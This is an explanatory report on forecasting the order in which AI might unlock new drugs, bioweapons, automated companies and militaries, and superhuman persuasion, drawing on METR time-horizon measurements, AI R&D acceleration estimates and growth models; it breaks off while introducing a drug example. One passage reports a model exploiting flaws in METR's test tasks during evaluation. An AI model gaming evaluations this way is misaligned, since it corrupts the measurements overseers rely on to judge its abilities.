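# Which technologies AI could unlock first: new drugs, bioweapons, automated companies and militaries, and superhuman persuasion

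## What is being forecast, and when does a technology count as unlocked?

Forecasting which technologies AI will unlock first is part of AI forecasting, the study of what artificial intelligence will be able to do and by when. Most work in the field is about AI systems themselves. This report is about the inventions they could produce, and the order in which those inventions would arrive if AI comes to do much of the world's scientific and engineering research. The order matters because governments and hospitals would prepare differently if new weapons came before new medicines than if the medicines came first.

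The question in its present form dates from March 2025, when William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argued that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, a figure they drew from a simple growth model. In the newsletter post announcing the paper, Forethought wrote that once AI systems begin to outshine human researchers, many technologies could come "in rapid succession", including "new miracle drugs and new bioweapons; automated companies and automated militaries", and superhuman prediction and persuasion.

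The six items in that sentence are paired by theme, a cure with a weapon and a company with an army, rather than listed in the order they would arrive, and the authors attach no dates to them. "Rapid succession" means only that the gaps would be short. Short gaps can still matter a good deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. At that pace, a defence developed six months after the weapon would be too late to use in the war.

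### Five technologies, three stages

Each of the five technologies other than prediction needs a definition precise enough to date its arrival. New drugs are medicines for which AI did much of the discovery work; to count as a "miracle", the newsletter's word, they must also be far better than current treatments. An AI-enabled bioweapon is one that its makers could not have produced, or not as easily, without AI. An automated company is a firm in which AI makes and carries out nearly all decisions and humans are at most owners or legal signatories, so a firm whose staff use AI all day does not qualify. An automated military is a force in which AI and machines do most of the planning, support and fighting that people do now. Superhuman persuasion means changing beliefs or behaviour more than the best human persuaders do, given the same audience, time and means. This excludes an AI that does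 better only because it can send a million messages overnight.

These definitions don't specify when a technology counts as unlocked. That could be at demonstration, when it works in a test; at first use, when someone relies on it outside a test; or at wide use, when it changes outcomes at scale.

| Technology | Demonstration | First use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | An AI-designed molecule has the intended effect in a laboratory test | Doctors prescribe it to patients outside trials | Such drugs lower illness or deaths across a population |
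| Automated company | AI runs a business in a trial | A firm with real customers and debts leaves nearly all decisions to AI | Such firms hold a substantial share of an industry |
| Automated military | AI and machines do most of a force's work in an exercise | A state depends on such a force in operations | Such forces decide wars, or deter them |
| Superhuman persuasion | AI beats the best human persuaders in a controlled experiment | A campaign, charity or seller relies on it | It moves elections, markets or public opinion |
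| Bioweapons | Assessed capability only | None | None |

Bioweapons need separate treatment because demonstrating one would mean building it, and first use would be an attack. Researchers can instead track assessed capability, which is how much evaluators think AI would add to what an attacker could do.

Which technology comes first can depend on the stage we count. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system designs a molecule that kills a resistant bacterium in the laboratory, in 2028 AI runs a business in a trial, and in 2029 a real firm hands its decisions over to AI. The drug is demonstrated first. But the molecule still has to go through human trials, which MacAskill and Moorhouse name among the experiments that nobody can easily speed up. If doctors first prescribe it in 2034, the automated company reaches first use five years before the drug.

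### Two starting points for the clock

Forecasters can start counting from today's AI or from the later point when AI can replace human researchers. The newsletter sentence uses the later point. Research-capable AI here means AI that can do most of the thinking work of a human researcher, from choosing experiments to interpreting results. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a collective version of this threshold called parity, which is reached when AI systems together can do almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can. In March 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. Parity differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which they borrow a definition based on individual skill that requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

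Counting from today and counting from parity can produce different orders. If chatbots already out-argue the best human persuaders, then superhuman persuasion counts as unlocked when we start from today, though research-capable AI had no part in it. Likewise, a drug that chemists put into trials in 2026 with some help from AI might win approval just after parity. A careless observer would then credit it to the technology explosion, the large and sustained rise in the rate of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect once AI does the research. How much the two orders differ depends on how long it takes to reach parity.

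### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of that distance comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time grows. In its simplest form the curve is

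p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and β the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, p is one half. With β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% succeeds four times in five only on tasks of up to 4 hours. METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built and METR evaluated in early 2026, fit that pattern: at least 16 hours at 50%, and about 4 hours at 80%. A headline horizon is therefore a length at which the model fails every second time.

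By mid-2026, METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test strong models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so one or two lucky runs could change a strong model's result. The result also depended on how METR scored cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

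Statisticians have also questioned the unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. Letting them vary changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

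In November, METR addressed the shortage of tasks with a new suite of much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they acknowledge in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". On the new suite, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand, from Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who took them from the news site The Information. If these figures hold, progress has sped up since MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. They cited a doubling time of seven months and extrapolated to month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would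 reach tasks that take a working month by the summer of 2027, after two doublings. The factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis would move that date by only about four months.

Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to pick a research direction is much harder, because the direction's value may take months to show. Research-capable AI has to choose experiments as well as carry them out, so this weakness bears directly on how near parity is.

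*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles in-house tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from general capability scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is.

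A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, if performance on real work grows as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam argues that it doesn't, because he finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now give agents harder tasks, the success rate understates the gain. Naam's argument about the level of ability is therefore stronger than his argument about how fast it is growing.

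### AI at work on AI research

Other measures assess research directly, almost all of it research on AI, and most come from the companies that sell the models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, people had still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

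OpenAI published an update in November with a revised method. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building the environments in which models train and take tests, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

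OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. But the same staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas to test. One of them doubted that this advantage would last long. By OpenAI's account, then, its agents are valuable assistants but do not yet choose what to research.

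Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post, it put the share at 26% as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings, so they were in effect rating themselves. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

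Brinsa's account of the private version rests on METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. On 5 November they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The headline rests on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which since October 2025 has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

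That number depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, which would inflate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, does not explain the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

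Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so its estimate deserves more weight than the company's figures, but less than a result that others could check.

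The pace could double even if AI falls well short of replacing researchers. Anthropic's staff use their models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if AI speeds up single tasks six- or twelvefold, the company as a whole may move only twice as fast, because other steps, such as waiting for a training run to finish, take as long as before.

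Tests by outside researchers support the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the research in both cases. This is a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since July. In a later trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

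### How near is parity?

The METR assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a loop in which AI improves AI at a growing rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said that it had changed its mind on this several times during the assessment and had no confidence in the conclusion.

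On the evidence up to November 2026, AI had not reached parity. Reaching it within two or three years was a serious possibility, but the case for that date rested largely on extrapolation. The early dates also refer to AI that automates AI research, where most experiments run on computers and produce results within hours or days. Parity in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense is broader and covers almost all the thinking that goes into research of every kind, including medicine and engineering. A model could automate AI research in 2027 and still lack the data and practical knowledge to choose the next experiment in a biology laboratory.

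## Why would some technologies arrive before others?

Suppose AI does reach parity. How much faster technology would then advance depends on how research effort turns into progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this with a formula that economists use for the growth of ideas:

(dA/dt) / A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists measure it by total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The left side is the growth rate of A. S is research effort, counted in researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

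The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ accounts for "stepping on toes", economists' term for researchers duplicating some of one another's work when they work at the same time. With λ at ¾, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. β measures the strength of "fishing out", in which researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Bloom's team estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same pace.

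If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, close to its average since 1930, the formula gives long-run technology growth of λ × 4% / β, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate for ten years. Research effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), about 21.5, to reach that rate immediately. It would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain the rate, because researchers would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. That growth would multiply effort by another 29 over ten years, making the total increase roughly 620-fold. In practice effort would not jump overnight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if it grows smoothly it has to double every year, or increase about 1,000-fold over the decade.

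They expect AI to supply far more than this. In their conservative scenario, developers can't increase the computing power used for training once AI reaches parity, and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

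### Experiments and equipment

These figures leave out the physical side of research. To include it, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The weights come from American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending. If P does not grow, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times larger, and thinking then has to grow by about 57% a year instead of 40%. This raises the total increase in thinking required from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

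The formula behind this allowance multiplies thinking by equipment, which generously assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, that AI researchers first do the tasks they can divide among themselves, until almost nothing remains except experiments that must be run one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises technology growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a little more than tenfold, before any allowance for fishing out. They concede that their case is no longer clear on this assumption.

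They credit this objection to the economist Phil Trammell. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that doubling all the inputs to a factory can at least produce twice as many of the same goods, whereas two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. He argues that models of technological development lack a parameter for how well researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results.

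MacAskill and Moorhouse still give several reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade. With so much thinking available, AI could plan each experiment to yield as much information as possible, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Finally, overall progress is an average across fields, and they write that even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas could add up to a century's worth.

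A forecast of a technology explosion is about average progress across fields. If a century's progress can happen without any in medicine, we can't infer from that forecast alone when new drugs will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

### How waiting limits the speed-up

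Much of the unevenness comes from waiting time, the part of a project that more or faster thinking does not shorten. Say a project takes T years without AI, and waiting makes up a share w of that. If AI speeds up the thinking k-fold, the project takes wT + (1 − w)T/k years. Dividing T by this gives

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

AI that speeds up thinking would shorten a project less if more of the project's time goes to experiments and trials. In an invented example, a medical treatment and a program for running warehouses would each take ten years to develop without AI. The treatment's developers spend six of those years waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, while the program needs half a year of trials. If AI did the thinking 100 times as fast, but the waiting and trials took as long as before, the treatment would take 6.04 years (6 years plus a hundredth of 4 years), a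 speed-up of about 1.7. The program would take about 0.6 years (half a year plus a hundredth of 9.5 years), a speed-up of about 17, and would be ready almost five and a half years before the treatment.

Beyond a certain point, faster thinking hardly helps. However large k is, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/w, which is 1.67 for the treatment and 20 for the program. If thinking were already 100 times faster, making it instantaneous would bring the treatment forward by only two weeks, while halving the six years of waiting would bring it forward by three years.

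The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but AI could change it. Developers could test several candidates at once, and a good simulation could make some experiments unnecessary. AI could also reduce failures by helping developers choose better candidates. If the treatment's six years consist of three two-year attempts and only the last succeeds, an AI that picks the right candidate at the start saves four years, even if no experiment runs faster. But if AI produces promising ideas much faster than anyone builds laboratories, waits could grow as projects queue for the same equipment and volunteers. The formula also leaves out the progress a project has already made. A drug already in trials when AI reaches parity may be ready before a program that nobody has begun.

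### Amodei's five limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a broader account of what intelligence cannot speed up. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else it needs. Amodei listed five such limits.

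- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to reply. Many experiments also have to come in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A more intelligent physicist would face the same shortage.
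- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

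The speed of the outside world and the lack of data limit new drugs more than the other technologies. Human constraints limit drugs, automated companies and armies, though a government can change many of the rules for its own army. Complexity matters when success depends on how other people react, as in markets, wars and elections. Physical laws hardly affect the order, since none of the five technologies seems to require breaking one.

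Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because AI could help develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or build instruments that collect the missing data. He also thinks that some delays come from slow thinking. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, although no experiment had to run for that long. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because experiments and equipment need a certain number of rounds of trial and error. Amodei sells AI and trained as a biologist, so he has a commercial interest in optimism and direct experience of the delays.

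### Who is trying, and what counts as success?

Amodei's list covers how fast a project could go, but the order also depends on which projects people choose to pursue. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) argued that forecasters had paid far too little attention to which of AI's large effects would come first. It proposed five factors for working out the order.

The first factor on Forethought's list is technical requirements, meaning which abilities a technology needs and whether there is a shorter route to it. Attention and investment covers who is already working on the technology, who will have reason to, and who might resist it. A technology with thousands of engineers and paying customers can arrive before an easier one that nobody funds. Time to transformation is how long a working version takes to change the world. Forethought also suggests comparing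 technologies, since the existence of one can be evidence about another. For example, an AI that could plan and supply a whole military campaign could probably already manage a manufacturer's deliveries. The last factor is deliberate effort. Funders and governments may speed up one technology because they want it to arrive before another, so a forecast can change the order by influencing what they choose to speed up.

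The five technologies in this report differ in three further ways, the most important being whether the product is the AI itself or something the AI designs. If a model can persuade people or manage a business, its developer can offer that ability to millions of users as soon as it releases the model. But someone still has to manufacture a molecule or drone that a model designs.

Technologies also differ in how quickly developers can tell whether an attempt worked. Fast feedback shortens each round of trial and error and helps developers train models, as it has in coding. But fast feedback can be misleading, as when a business has a profitable week but goes bankrupt within a year.

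Finally, some technologies require permission. A regulator can keep a working drug off the market, while someone using a chatbot to persuade voters usually needs no approval.

| Technology | What AI has to provide | How soon results show | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | A design that others make and test | Weeks or months in the laboratory, often years in patients | Regulators and ethics boards |
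| Automated company | Mostly its own decisions and work | Days for sales, years for solvency | Owners, and lawmakers where the law requires a human signatory |
| Automated military | Its own decisions, plus large numbers of machines | Days in an exercise, but fully only in war | The government that commands it |
| Superhuman persuasion | Its own words | Minutes for a stated opinion, months for a lasting change | Usually nobody |
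| Bioweapons | Help to people who must still do the physical work | Evaluators can judge only the help | Nobody, since attackers ignore the laws against them |

On these three differences alone, persuasion should come early and drugs late. Automated companies need much the same things from AI as persuasion does, but their results take longer to judge. Automated militaries need factories as well as software, so their timing depends partly on the industrial explosion, the rapid growth of production once machines replace most human labour. The timing of bioweapons is harder to predict because their makers don't have to wait for permission but are still slowed by the physical work.

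### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The argument so far assumes that a slow step holds up everything around it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones examines how far this is true. He divides the research in a field into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, from computers to microscopes. How much AI speeds up the field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and a bottleneck parameter, θ, that describes how the tasks combine.

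At θ = 1, the tasks' results combine as an ordinary average, so a very good result on one task can make up for failure on another. At θ = 0 they multiply, as thinking and equipment do in MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance. At θ = −1 they combine as a harmonic mean, so the weakest tasks dominate the result. Jones notes that Amdahl's Law, the computer science rule for how much a faster part speeds up a whole system, has this harmonic-mean form. The waiting-time formula is Amdahl's Law applied to a project.

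Jones works through a case in which machines take a third of research spending and θ is −1. If the machines became infinitely productive, the field would progress only 2.25 times as fast. A factor of 1.5 comes from the machines' tasks no longer delaying the rest, and another 1.5 from spending the freed third of the budget on human researchers. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, because it could not replace equipment such as particle accelerators, the field would progress 1.44 times as fast.

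The maximum speed-up is much higher if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, it is fourfold if AI does a quarter of the human tasks and 225-fold if it does 90%. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI does about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Once AI does 80%, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to become only about ten times as productive as before. For Jones, then, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

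The evidence for θ = −1 is only suggestive. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that θ was below zero in every field and near −1 in the median one. They measured differences between the people in research teams, so applying the result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points to past breakthroughs in single tasks. His computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem in biology but did not greatly speed up drug design.

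In both examples, a machine does one task extremely well. AI at parity would take over almost all the thinking tasks in a field at once, and Jones's own ceilings are high for that case. His evidence is therefore stronger against forecasts for today's specialised tools than against forecasts for research-capable AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion also depends heavily on θ. They assume that thinking makes up 70% of research and everything else 30%. With those shares and θ at −1, Jones's formula implies that infinitely productive thinking would raise the rate of progress about 11-fold, provided that laboratories spent the money they saved on experiments. The rate would then fall as ideas became harder to find. A century of progress in a decade would therefore require many more laboratories, whereas with θ at 0 more thinking would be enough. Jones adds that slow fields may also hold back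 the whole economy, so rapid progress in mathematics would raise average living standards less than MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply about averages suggests.

Researchers who disagree about the size of the speed-up still expect much the same order. Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could transform fields such as pure mathematics and software design, but expects drug development and particle physics to speed up only modestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse rank the fields similarly.

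Even software research has a bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a bottleneck parameter of −0.2, which represents a much weaker bottleneck than Jones's median. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30-fold at most. That would still be a dramatic change, and it wouldn't require clinical trials or new factories.

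Progress in software might eventually speed up the slower fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields that feed one another, in an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other fields, and growth becomes explosive within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. If that is right, progress in software would eventually pay for the laboratories that medicine lacks, and the gaps between technologies would narrow, though software would still have a head start of several years.

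### Could AI research run ahead of everything else?

The size of that head start depends on whether AI can speed up AI research enough to sustain the acceleration. Technologies commonly help researchers develop their successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, but the effect was far too weak to keep going.

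Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback in AI has to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The condition is

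direct effect + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much easier or harder past efficiency improvements make it to find the next ones. The product in brackets is the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1, but if the total is below 1, progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

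Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, though they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

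Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill described the estimate's calibration as "very loose" in a July note on the paper, published by METR (2026). They listed several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The self-reported gains are a weak basis for the estimate because engineers may overstate how much AI helps them.

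The paper's distinction between narrow and broad abilities is its most useful part for predicting which technologies would come first. AI could become extremely good at improving AI algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work. AI research would then advance quickly for a time while companies, armies and laboratories changed much more slowly. If the gains are broad, persuasion and business management should improve along with AI research, because the model does both itself. New drugs would have to wait for experiments in either case.

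### How long does adoption take?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even rapid advances in AI would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill or ruin people, because users need evidence that a system is safe, which takes time to gather.

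This argument is strong for wide use but weaker for the demonstration stage, which needs only one working example. It hardly applies to bioweapons, since a single group could do great harm with a method that nobody else adopts. The historical evidence on speed is also mixed. Forethought accepts that adoption can cause real delays, but argues that it can be swift, and feel sudden, once a technology becomes good enough. Electric motors required new factory layouts, whereas a new AI model can often replace an old one in software a company already runs.

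Technologies also face their longest delays at different stages. Amodei observes that medicines are cumbersome to develop but generally do reach patients once they exist, so most of a drug's delay comes before it is first used. An automated company may face most of its delay afterwards, while owners, customers and courts learn whether to trust it. Automated companies could therefore be first used years before a new drug and still take longer to become widespread.

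These arguments lead to six questions to ask of each technology:

1. Which abilities does it still need, and does today's AI have them?
2. How much of the remaining work is waiting, and could AI shorten or avoid it?
3. Does AI provide the product itself, or does somebody have to build what it designs?
4. How quickly and reliably can developers tell whether it works?
5. Who is paying for it, and who could refuse permission?
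6. Once it works, how much do people and organisations have to change before it has a large effect?

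## How soon could AI produce new drugs?

Most candidate drugs fail somewhere in a long series of tests. Researchers begin by choosing a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease, and then look for a molecule that changes how the protein behaves. They test promising molecules in cells and animals. If a molecule seems safe, doctors give it to people in three phases of clinical trials, and finally a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to allow its sale. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

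| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that move on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Find a cause of the disease and something that acts on it | 2½ to 4 years | – | Mostly thinking, with laboratory work to check ideas |
| Animal tests | Look for harm and benefit before people take the drug | Months or more | – | Mostly waiting |
| Phase I | Find a safe dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Mostly waiting |
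| Phase II | Look for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Mostly waiting |
| Phase III | Compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Mostly waiting |
| Review | Check the evidence | About half a year at the FDA's faster pace | – | Reading and judgement |

The pass rates for the three trial phases come from the FDA, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Together, they imply that only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through Phase III. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, gives a success rate of about 10% in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Her average for Phase III alone is 57.8%, about twice the FDA's figure, so the two sources probably define success differently.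 By either count, roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

Once trials begin, developers still have to choose the dose, the patients and the outcome to measure, and a poor choice can make a good drug fail. But most of a trial is spent waiting while patients are recruited and followed.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill from the Hong Kong-listed biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is the most informative example of AI's role in the first stage. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

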